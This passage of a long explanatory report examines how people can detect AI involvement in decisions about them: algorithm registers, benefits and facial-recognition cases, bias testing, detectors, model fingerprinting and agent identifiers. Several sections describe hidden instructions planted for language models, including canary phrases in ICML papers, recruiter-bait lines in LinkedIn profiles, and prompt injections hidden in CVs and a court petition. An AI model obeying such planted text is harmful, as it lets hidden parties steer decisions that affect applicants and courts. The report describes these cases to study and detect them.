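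The Dutch register is much larger, and grew from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 the following June, according to Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Amsterdam had published 69 and Maastricht none. In December 2024, the Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) put the register at only 2% complete after two years. The register has grown since then, but nobody can calculate a new percentage without knowing how many algorithms the government has.

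In 2025 the finance ministry told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the tax authority had 84 algorithms with a significant impact on people. It had dealt with 39 of them, some in combined entries, and published 35 descriptions. The benefits office, at the centre of the childcare benefits affair described below, would not finish registering its own algorithms until 2026.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the vendor of the bank's hiring product would have to publish its name, the product's purpose, and a basic description of the data and logic in the EU database. But according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, private deployers don't have to register. Leila could therefore learn that the product exists without learning that the bank uses it. A public agency would have to register its own use and link to the developer's entry.

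A developer that decides its recruitment product isn't high-risk must still register it. Since the July 2026 amendments, the developer no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the product.

Henning (2026) points out in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that legislators postponed most of the high-risk rules but not the article on registration. Developers may therefore have been required to register since 2 August 2026, even though the database will not open until the second half of 2027.

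### New York relies on agencies to report themselves

New York City lists its agencies' algorithmic tools under a different law from the one that requires hiring notices. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) includes a tool only if it uses machine learning or similar data analysis, helps to make decisions or carry out policy, and materially affects the public. The number of listed tools rose by 56% in 2025, but 39 of the 58 agencies that took part reported none.

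Agencies seem to apply the conditions very differently. The Department of Environmental Protection listed its use of Google's Gemini to draw an icon for a noise app (City & State, *How NYC government is using AI*, 2026), while the Department of Buildings listed nothing.

State auditors had asked about the Department of Buildings in 2023, and officials there said they used no AI. But the auditors found that the department let facade inspectors use AI to look for defects and did not require them to report it, according to The Forum, a local newspaper. At a council hearing in October 2024, Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked why the tool was missing from the list. Alex Foard, from the city's technology office, replied that agencies must identify their own tools and certify that they have complied. Foard added that "we accept that certification", according to the transcript, citymeetings.nyc's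 *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024).

The Department of Buildings may have a defence, because the law covers tools that "the agency has used" and building owners hire the facade inspectors. But the technology office didn't offer that explanation, and Foard could not say why the tool was missing.

In a follow-up audit, which Smart Cities Dive dates to 27 August 2026, the State Comptroller's office found that agencies were still not clearly reporting their use of AI to the technology office or the public. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) quotes the Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, as saying that the city "still does not maintain a complete inventory". The city replied, correctly, that its latest list had a record number of tools. But the record could reflect better reporting, more AI or both, and only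 an independent search could show which.

New York's city council has created an office to oversee city agencies' AI tools. Under the laws described in *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office* (New York City Council, 2025), the office will audit these tools, investigate complaints from the public and publish a list of the systems it has assessed before use. It was due by June 2026. By early September, the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing about the office's work.

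### Why an entry doesn't identify a decision

Even a complete register describes the tools a public body uses, rather than the individual cases in which it used them. New York's child welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services, has published a detailed entry for a model that predicts severe harm to children. The model ranks open investigations by predicted risk, and a quality assurance team reviews the highest-ranked ones, about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 each year.

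Suppose a parent under investigation by the agency reads this entry. She learns that the agency built the model itself, that the model uses records of earlier investigations and time in foster care, and that the agency scores every child in an active investigation. But she can't find out from it whether her family was among the roughly 6% selected for extra review. Her caseworker can't tell her the score, because the agency doesn't share scores with its investigators or the review team.

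Other entries are even less specific. The New York Police Department's entry for facial recognition names the supplier, DataWorks, but describes the people affected as the "general population" and the frequency of use as "not specified".

The list can also come out too late to help someone challenge a decision. If an agency first used a tool in January 2025, the public would see it on the list in March 2026, but New Yorkers normally have four months to challenge a city agency's decision in court.

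An agency could solve much of this by naming the tool on the decision letter and linking to the register. French law already comes close to requiring this. An administrative decision about an individual that is based on an algorithm must include an explicit statement that an algorithm was used, and since July 2020 a fully automated decision without that statement has been void.

### How people found out about two benefits systems

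In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the benefits office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded that they repay years of support. Parents knew about the demands at once, but it took years for the public to learn what part software had played.

In 2014 the office stopped payments to several hundred parents who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented many of them, began challenging the decisions. The national ombudsman investigated and reported in August 2017 that the office had treated 232 families unfairly. From 2018, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published internal information, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, repeatedly questioned ministers. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely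 blacked out.

The Dutch data protection authority then investigated, using powers that none of the others had. In July 2020 it reported that the office had scored applications for risk with a self-learning model, and that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International later found that these staff were not told the reasons for a high score, so even the official handling a case could not have explained it to the parent.

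The Eindhoven parents had come under suspicion through their childminding agency, not necessarily through this model, but their complaints led to the inquiries that exposed the model. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' records with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when they didn't match. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work. If nobody replied in time, the system could find the person guilty of fraud without human involvement. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, plus interest.

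Some people first learned they had been accused of fraud when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. They could see that they owed money, but not that an automated system was involved. Lawyers were better placed to notice the system because they saw many similar cases. A University of Michigan law clinic was handling a surge of fraud appeals, and in April 2015 a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. Journalists and the state's auditor general also investigated. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year, and when it reviewed 22,427 of them, it found 93% were wrong. After the state's supreme court allowed a separate case to proceed, Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million.

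Freedom of information requests can bring out documents without a lawsuit or a scandal. Anyone can make one, although the public body can refuse on various grounds. The Public Law Project used one to get the Department for Work and Pensions' fairness analysis of a machine-learning model that looks for fraud in claims for benefit advances. *The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that the analysis had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model flagged. The public can learn from such documents how a tool treats groups, but a claimant would have to ask for her own data to find out whether the model flagged her.

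### Facial recognition and the missing match

Police use of facial recognition is especially hard to detect because they can reach the same arrest on paper without mentioning it. A typical case might go like this:

1. An officer uploads a picture from a security camera, and the software returns a list of similar faces from a database of police photos.
2. A detective chooses one of them and puts that person's photo in a line-up with several others.
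3. A witness picks the photo.
4. The detective asks for an arrest warrant, writing that a witness identified the suspect.

Even if every word of the warrant application is true, the defence doesn't learn why this person was in the line-up or who else was on the software's list. The witness's choice is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the software searched a large database for people who resemble the culprit. If it found the wrong man, he probably looks enough like the culprit to mislead a witness too.

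In October 2024, *The Washington Post* reported on how often police tell defendants that they used facial recognition. It examined records from police departments in 15 states, covering more than 1,000 criminal investigations in which officers had used the technology. Officers often wrote that they had identified someone "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer. In Miami, where searches had led to at least 186 arrests, the newspaper found that only about one in 16 of the people arrested had been told about the facial recognition. That count relied on public reports and interviews with some of the defendants and lawyers, so it may have missed some disclosures, but probably too few to change the finding that most people were not told.

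In 2016, researchers at Georgetown University reported that the sheriff in Pinellas County, Florida, had run a facial recognition system for about 15 years. The county's public defender said his office had never received any information about the system as evidence that might help a defendant.

Robert Williams learned by chance that software had helped identify him as a suspect. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after software matched his old driving licence photo to footage from the shop and a security contractor, who had seen only the footage, picked him from a line-up. During questioning, Williams held the picture of the thief beside his own face, and a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police can no longer arrest someone based only on a software match followed by a line-up.

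Police in New York also used a facial recognition search and then a line-up before arresting Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert, in April 2025. He was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. The city's register contained nothing that could have warned him, and his lawyers had to piece together what had happened.

Police commonly justify withholding a match from the defence by saying that it is only a lead, like an anonymous tip, and that they rely on the evidence they collect afterwards. This is a poor reason to withhold the match when the later evidence depends on it, though it would be a good reason not to present the match to a jury as proof of guilt.

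US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the defendant, including evidence that only the police hold. Courts have disagreed about whether this covers the results of facial recognition software. Willie Lynch, convicted in Florida of selling crack cocaine, asked for the other photos the software had returned. In 2018 an appeals court refused because he had not shown that they would have changed the outcome, which he could hardly have done without seeing them.

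A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Arteaga* in 2023. Two witnesses had picked Francisco Arteaga from line-ups after a facial recognition search. The court ruled that he was entitled to information about the search, including the software's maker, its error rates and the other candidates, because he needed it to challenge the identification. This is the better approach, since the other candidates could include someone who looks more like the culprit, which the defendant could use as evidence.

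Washington and Colorado require agencies that used facial recognition on a criminal defendant to tell the defendant before trial. A Maryland law in force since October 2024 also requires prosecutors to identify the systems and databases searched. These laws help only people who are charged, and they fail if a detective never records the search. New Orleans police had to report their use of facial recognition to the city council. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that officers had been acting on live alerts from a private camera network, and that the department's reports had included none of those cases.

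Article 49 of the EU AI Act places entries for high-risk systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control in a section of the EU database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. A suspect in Vienna will therefore be unable to look up which system the police have or whether they used it on her.

### Would disclosure help people cheat?

Public bodies often argue that if they explain how they look for fraud, fraudsters will adapt. The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows them to leave out information that could enable the "gaming" of a process or harm law enforcement. The concern is reasonable for some details. For example, if a benefits office checks every claim with rent above £900 and publishes that figure, dishonest claimants will report slightly less.

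The risk of gaming is a much less convincing reason to withhold a tool's existence, supplier or role, because these details don't tell anyone how to get past the tool. When the DWP released its fairness analysis, it withheld details of which groups the model was more likely to flag, arguing that they could help fraudsters. But claimants can't easily game a factor they can't change, such as age. If the Dutch benefits office had disclosed that it used nationality, this would mainly have exposed discrimination sooner.

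SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined data from many agencies to flag possible fraud. The state refused to publish the risk model and its indicators because, it said, people could adjust their behaviour. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected that nobody could check how the model worked and that the law didn't require the state to tell people it had processed their data.

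Agencies can also limit gaming without keeping everything secret. They can select some claims for checks at random, so that even people who know the rules can't be sure of avoiding a check. They can let an auditor or a judge see details that are risky to publish, much as the EU's court requires when a company claims a trade secret. They can wait until an investigation is over before telling the person what prompted it.

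A claimant accused of fraud mostly needs to see the record that contradicts her account. Michigan could have told each person which employer's figures didn't match and for which weeks. Claimants who had told the truth could then have asked the employer for a correction. The notice would have revealed little to people hiding a job, since they already knew about it.

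## What can be inferred from outside

Someone who gets no notice and no reasons still has some evidence, such as when the reply came, how it was worded and what happened to other applicants. They can also run their own tests or join a group that does. Most of these methods need no help from the deployer, but many don't show whether software made the decision.

### Weighing a sign

A quick rejection doesn't show that an AI system assessed the application. Suppose Leila applies for a job at an insurance company at 11.40 pm and gets a rejection at 11.52 pm. A fixed eligibility rule could have rejected her just as quickly, for example because of her answer about her notice period. Or the company may have filled the job that afternoon and scheduled a rejection email to everyone on its list for just before midnight.

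The value of a sign depends on its likelihood ratio: how common it is when the suspicion is true, divided by how common it is when the suspicion is false. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before Leila takes the sign into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The figures in this example are invented. Half of the rejections from companies like this one follow an assessment by software, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Of those rejections, 6% arrive within minutes at night, since most companies wait a day or two before sending bad news. Of the other rejections, 4% arrive that way, 3% because of fixed rules and 1% because of scheduled emails. The likelihood ratio is 6 divided by 4, or 1.5, so the posterior odds are 3 to 2. The probability that Leila's rejection followed an assessment by software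 therefore rises from 50% to only 60%.

If she were certain that she had passed every fixed rule, the scheduled email would be the only innocent explanation left. The ratio would then be 6 and the probability 86%. But application forms rarely say which answers lead to rejection. The probability also depends on what share of the rejections followed an assessment by software. If only a tenth did, the same ratio of 6 would give a probability of 40%.

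Collecting more examples of the same sign may not help. If 50 people hear from the company at 11.52 pm, a scheduled email is a more likely explanation than 50 separate assessments. A sign that is equally common with and without the software has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence that the software was used. Workday made essentially this point about applicants who described the same outcomes at employers that used its software and employers that didn't.

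### Paired applications

In a paired test, researchers send employers made-up applications that match in everything relevant to the job but differ in one trait, then compare how often the employers respond. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the design to a 2004 study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who varied whether the name on a CV sounded Black or White.

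The largest such study, by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it found that applicants with distinctively Black names faced discrimination at 7% of the jobs. A more recent study, *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), sent four randomly generated CVs to each of 9,220 job postings, 36,880 applications in all.

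Tests have to be this big because employers ignore most applications, whoever sends them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 25% response rate and a 23% one, researchers would need roughly 7,000 applications of each kind. If Leila sent the bank two CVs under different names and heard back about only one, that could easily be chance. The published studies may not help her much either. The 2026 study kept the employers anonymous by agreement, so she can't check whether the bank was among them.

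A paired test shows whether outcomes are biased, but it can't show whether the employer used AI. A prejudiced recruiter and a biased model can produce the same gap in outcomes between the two names, and software that treats both names alike will produce no gap.

Researchers can also run the test directly on a language model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), models evaluated 24,024 pairs of fictitious Black and White candidates for 6,006 real job postings. The researchers knew that a model had produced every result, which nobody testing an employer from outside can know. But a test like this can't show which employers use these models or whether they give them the same instructions.

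### Pooling people's records

People can also pool the data that a company holds about each of them. Uber drivers in the UK did this with the help of Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes access requests for gig workers. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 1.5 million trips that 258 drivers donated.

Uber drivers already knew that an algorithm set their pay, but they couldn't see how it divided each fare. In 2023 Uber replaced its fixed 25% share with "dynamic" pricing, which set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately. The app didn't show drivers the fare, and Uber forbade them to ask passengers what they had paid.

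Uber's replies to the access requests included fares. The typical reply contained 40 to 45 files, and the researchers had to match payments to trips by time because the data had no trip numbers. They found that Uber's average share was still 25%, as the company had said, but its median share had risen to 29%. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, and its share tended to be larger when the fare was higher. Of the 114 drivers with records covering the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

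One driver's records could not have shown this pattern, but the researchers acknowledge that the study has limits. The drivers were volunteers, who may have had more problems with Uber than most, and they were a tiny part of a workforce of about 100,000. Passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed over the period, so the study can't show how much of the fall in pay the new pricing caused. And Uber's data omitted passengers' fares for about a year.

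Rejected job applicants could use the same method to investigate how strongly an employer relies on its software, which matters under the European Court's SCHUFA ruling. Suppose 40 people who scored below the employer's cut-off of 60 obtain their records and find that all of them were rejected. If they were a random sample of low scorers, they could be 95% confident that recruiters overrule a failing score less than about 7% of the time. But the sample probably wouldn't be random, because applicants who advanced despite a failing score have less reason to join. The group would also need the employer to include the scores in its replies.

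Pooled results can also point to a shared vendor. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, the vendor's models recommended rejecting 10% from all four. If the recommendations had been independent, each with the overall rejection rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues found no such clustering of rejections among the 83,000 made-up applications, where employers probably used a mixture of vendors and human screeners.

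That comparison is suggestive, but Kline and colleagues designed their CVs to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and several human recruiters might independently reject the same weak candidate. A person rejected by ten employers therefore can't conclude that one algorithm caused the rejections.

### Phrases meant only for software

A tester can also hide a harmless request in a document so that human readers won't see it but a language model might follow it. If an unusual phrase from the request turns up in the reply, a model almost certainly read the document.

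The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) did this in 2026 to catch peer reviewers, the researchers who assess papers for it, who had agreed not to use language models and used them anyway. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain the procedure:

1. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
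2. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, asking a model to use both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the finished reviews for the phrases.
4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had merely pointed out the hidden text.

The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. They rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule.

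The random choice makes a match very strong evidence. If an honest reviewer happens to use ten phrases from the list, the chance that the organisers picked two of those ten for that paper is about one in 320 million. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at one in 10,000.

A missing phrase is much weaker evidence. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could notice the hidden text or rewrite the model's answer. If a model followed the instruction 80% of the time and the reviewer changed nothing, a missing phrase would lower a 50% probability that the reviewer used the model to about 17%.

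Some people have tried similar requests on recruiters. NDTV reports that Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, put a line in his LinkedIn profile asking language models to include a recipe for flan, and later received a recruiter's message containing one. Tom's Hardware describes another LinkedIn user who asked in their profile to be addressed as "My Lord" and written to in Old English, and who received messages in that style.

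These cases are good evidence that software wrote the messages, although a recruiter who noticed the request could have complied as a joke. They don't show that software rejected anybody. The test is much less useful to Leila, because the model that read her CV returned only a score and the bank's email probably came from a template. It can work for her only if the model writes something that the bank later sends her, such as a summary of her application that she gets through an access request.

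### Detecting AI-written text

If nobody planted a phrase in advance, a detector can estimate from the style of a text whether AI wrote it. For someone who wants to challenge an employer, the most important figure is the false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector flags as AI-written.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors of AI-written text on passages of about 500 words that well-known authors wrote before 2022. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used essays submitted to a US master's programme before ChatGPT was available. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested one detector on web pages from a control period. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that general-purpose language models can now detect AI-written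 text about as well as specialised detectors.

| Test | Detector | Human writing wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0 of 495 passages |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0 of 495 passages |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 passages |
| Isley and colleagues | Pangram | 0.3% of applicants |
| Isley and colleagues | GPTZero, high-confidence results only | 0.8% of applicants |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pangram | 2 of 20,100 pages |
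| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model | 1 of 9,687 documents |

The rates in the admissions study are per applicant, and each applicant submitted several essays that a detector could flag. The rates were also higher when the researchers counted "mixed" results, meaning text that a detector attributes partly to AI. Free tools can have far higher error rates. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from BFI at the University of Chicago, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

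Detectors also miss some AI text. Epoch AI found that detectors caught nearly everything models wrote from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% of passages in which a model imitated a particular author.

None of these tools is well suited to Leila's two-sentence rejection. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?*, an article on the research behind the BFI brief, reports that the commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages of under 50 words. Even a correct result would be weak evidence of how the decision was made. A recruiter who read her CV carefully might ask a chatbot to draft the email, and a fully automatic system might send a template that a person wrote.

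A detector could be more useful on a longer document offered as proof that a human was involved. Suppose the bank tells Leila that a recruiter reviewed her application and sends her the recruiter's 500-word assessment. She thinks there is a 10% chance that software wrote it, and then Pangram flags it as AI. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught every passage that a model had written from a simple prompt and flagged none of the 495 human ones. That result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, so a flag is at least roughly 165 times as likely if software wrote the text as if a person did. Leila's prior odds of 1 to 9 become about 18 to 1, or a 95% chance that software wrote the assessment.

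That calculation assumes recruiters' notes resemble the blogs, stories and scientific papers in the test. It also leaves out a third possibility, that the recruiter reached a conclusion and had software write it up. GPTZero, for example, counts human text that AI has rewritten as "AI written". The flag would give Leila a good reason to ask the bank how it produced the assessment, but it wouldn't show whether a person or software made the decision.

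### Working out which model it was

Language models choose their words partly at random, but each model has its own pattern of likely answers, which researchers can use as a statistical fingerprint. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for customers who want to check whether a company is giving them the model they pay for.

The customer sends the same prompts many times to the company's service and to a trusted copy of the model. The test then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, counting the positions at which they have the same word or piece of a word. It calculates

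distance = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

where *A* is the average number of matches between two answers from the trusted copy, *B* is the average between two answers from the service, and *C* is the average between one answer from each. If both sources run the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If *A* and *B* are both 12 but *C* is only 8, the distance is 8. To check whether chance could explain that, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often a distance that large appears.

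The test typically detected a modified model 77.4% of the time, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. The modifications included compressing the model to save money and adding a statistical watermark to its output. Complete substitutions were easier to detect, except between closely related models. Gao and colleagues then tested nine companies that sold access to four of Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per test. Eleven of the 31 combinations of company and model gave answers that differed from the original models' answers.

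Leila can't use this method because it depends on query access, the ability to send a system chosen inputs and read its outputs. Each application to the bank is one query, and the only output she sees is a rejection. She would also need to know the vendor's instructions to the model, because the same model produces different outputs under different instructions. A vendor or a regulator with access could use the method.

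Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited three unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Of the 24 combinations of reseller and model tested, 11 failed a fingerprint check, and three more differed substantially from the official models. A vendor that bought access from such a reseller could unknowingly give Leila the wrong model name. The researchers caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model is running but doesn't prove it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that providers can avoid detection by switching models only some of the time. Stronger proofs require the deployer's cooperation.

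Recent models can sometimes identify which company's model wrote a single text, without querying that model. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, and asked other models to name the company whose model wrote each one. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight companies, accuracy was at most 35%. Opus 5.5 usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude, so a text it attributes to Anthropic could have come from either company's model.

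Analysing writing style might work on the 500-word assessment in Leila's file, although that study did not include recruiters' notes. It would not work on a score of 54 alone. The analysis would suggest who developed the language model but not which vendor's product contained it.

### Risks to the person who tests

Many people hide text in their CVs to cheat, so hidden text looks like cheating. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found hidden text in about 1% of 196,682 real CVs from the hiring platform hireEZ. More than 90% of it was extra material such as lists of skills, and the rest was instructions to the software. The platform now uses the researchers' detection methods in its product. According to Entrepreneur, the staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly a tenth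 of those it scans with AI.

An employer that finds Leila's harmless phrase may not believe she was only testing. The Star (2025) reports that one applicant who hid a prompt in his CV received five interview invitations within days, but that at least one recruiter found the prompt and rejected him. Another recruiter said some managers admired the trick and others thought it deceitful. The consequences can be worse outside hiring. The law firm Mintz (2026) says a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for hiding instructions to the court's AI in a petition.

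People can also be blamed for hidden text they didn't add. In 2026 NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, put hidden instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions. He withdrew his objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. Job applicants may not have their applications reconsidered, though Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, notes that some may have used a CV template without knowing that it contained hidden text.

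Paired tests carry different risks. Job sites commonly forbid fake profiles, and an applicant who sends a second CV under an invented name could lose her account or her chance of the job. *FairFare* (2025), a study of a tool that collects pay data from rideshare drivers, says that platforms have increasingly restricted access to their data and banned researchers' accounts. An Uber driver who asked passengers what they had paid would break the company's rules.

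Access requests are safer for individuals because the law gives them a right to the data. But a group that pools the replies holds sensitive records about many people. Worker Info Exchange processed the drivers' files on a single laptop that only a senior member of staff could use, and removed names and email addresses before sharing the data with the researchers.

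## Identifying an AI agent and the person behind it

Leila may not know what software the bank used, but she knows that the bank rejected her, so she knows whom to ask. Someone harmed by an AI agent may not know even that. Suppose Leila tutors maths and advertises on a local services website. She finds a review there, posted by an AI agent, claiming that she took payment for five lessons and never turned up. Before she can demand a correction or sue, she has to find the agent's operator, the person or organisation that set it running.

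Researchers and standards bodies have proposed agent identifiers, which are labels or credentials that show what an agent is and who is responsible for it. An identifier can help Leila only if the agent carries one, the website keeps it, and somebody is willing to tell her the name linked to it.

### The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless a reasonably observant person would find it obvious. Some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are exempt. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, because the July amendments that delayed the high-risk rules did not delay it.

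If an agent phoned Leila to book a lesson, it would have to make clear that it is software. But as Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *IDs for AI Systems*, people who get this kind of notice may still not know which system they are dealing with. They also don't learn who is behind the system.

The duty helps Leila even less with the review, because she never interacted with the agent. Article 50 separately requires deployers to label some AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A review of a maths tutor probably doesn't qualify, and the act doesn't count somebody who uses AI for purely personal purposes as a deployer.

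### What agents disclose now

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants, web browsers and business tools. They looked for anything that would let a user, a website or a third party recognise the agent.

| What the documentation shows | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No default practice of disclosing that the agent is AI | 21 |
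| A stable name and internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Web traffic made to look like a person using Chrome | 6 |
| A cryptographic signature on each web request | 1 |

The one that signs its requests is OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Makers of business tools generally leave disclosure to the customer that deploys the agent.

The researchers used public information and companies' replies, and only four companies sent substantive comments. They did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation suggests. The figures reflect the market at the end of 2025, and more agents may sign their requests now.

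Some companies promote an agent's resemblance to a human user as a feature. Browser Use advertises that its agent browses "like a human". Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for a user works like a human assistant, and so can ignore the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's comparison is reasonable when the agent reads a public page, but weaker when it buys or posts something, because a business can ask a human assistant who sent them.

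### Three proposals

*IDs for AI Systems* proposes a separate identifier for each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The model's name would not be enough, since millions of sessions can share a model and only one of them may have malfunctioned. The provider, the company that runs the agent for its users, would issue the identifier. The identifier would link to documentation about the system, a list of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created this one or that it created.

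Chan, Kolt and colleagues illustrate the last of these with a phone scam. An agent divides the calls among several sub-agents, which may run at different providers. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police use the identifiers to trace the sub-agents back to the original agent, then ask its provider who was using it, with a warrant if necessary. The researchers concede that the police might be able to trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, so the identifiers might only save time.

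*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on the person. It describes "identity binding", in which somebody verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this with car registration, where other drivers can see the number plate but not the owner's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity of the person or company behind an agent and release it when needed, for example for legal action. The paper leaves open who could request it and under what conditions, which matters most to Leila.

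They would also let auditors attach certificates to an agent about, for example, which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive information. They warn that certificates can mislead, and cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that the certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues focus on what the user has allowed the agent to do. They build on OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, the systems behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". In an ordinary login, the login company sends the website an ID token, a signed record with information about the user. South and colleagues would add a token describing the agent, and another in which the user authorises it to act within certain limits. A website could then see that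 a customer had allowed an agent to book lessons but not to post reviews.

| Proposal | What the identifier contains | Who issues it | Who can read it | How it leads to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDs for AI systems | A code for one session, with links to documentation, incidents and related agents | The provider | The user, the services and agents it contacts, and sometimes regulators | Through the provider's record of whose session it was |
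| Agent infrastructure | A similar code, plus certificates and a link to a legal identity | Providers, auditors and identity services | Those dealing with the agent, though the name can stay hidden | An intermediary releases the name |
| Authenticated delegation | Tokens for the user, the agent and the permission | The login company, the provider and the user | The service that receives the tokens | Through the user's ID token |

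All three depend on someone having checked a real identity. If the operator opened the account under an invented name, every token could be valid without identifying anyone real.

### How a signed web request works

The most developed scheme is the one that ChatGPT Agent uses a version of. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the details in a draft standard. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, and Major works at Google. A request goes like this:

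1. The provider creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed web address.
2. When the agent wants a page, it assembles a short text containing the website's domain, the address of the public key, the time, an expiry time and a code for the key.
3. The agent signs this text with the private key and sends the signature with its request.
4. The website fetches the public key from the address, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
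5. The website checks that the signature matches the text and the key. If it does, the website can record the address and decide whether to let the agent in.

A simplified example of RSA, one method of signing, shows why the website doesn't need the private key. Suppose the provider publishes the numbers 55 and 3 and keeps the private key, 27, secret. The agent reduces its text to a number, say 8, using a standard calculation that anyone can repeat. It then raises 8 to the power of 27 and divides by 55. The remainder, 2, is the signature. The website raises 2 to the power of 3 and gets 8, which matches the text. If someone changed the text so that it reduced to 9, the check would fail. With 55, an outsider could soon work out the private key, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes that impractical.

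The website also has to look up the key under the address that came with the request. If it only checked that it had seen the key before, it could attribute the request to the wrong provider.

A valid signature proves that someone holding the provider's key signed that short text. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. The signed text also doesn't have to include what the agent posted. Meunier and Major made that part optional because most automated requests only fetch a page. This is sensible for controlling traffic, but it makes the signature weaker evidence for Leila. The log might prove that an agent contacted the website at 9.14 am, but not that it sent the review. If the signature covers only the website's domain, anyone who intercepts it could also reuse it there with different content until it expires. The draft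 recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

### Where the standards stand

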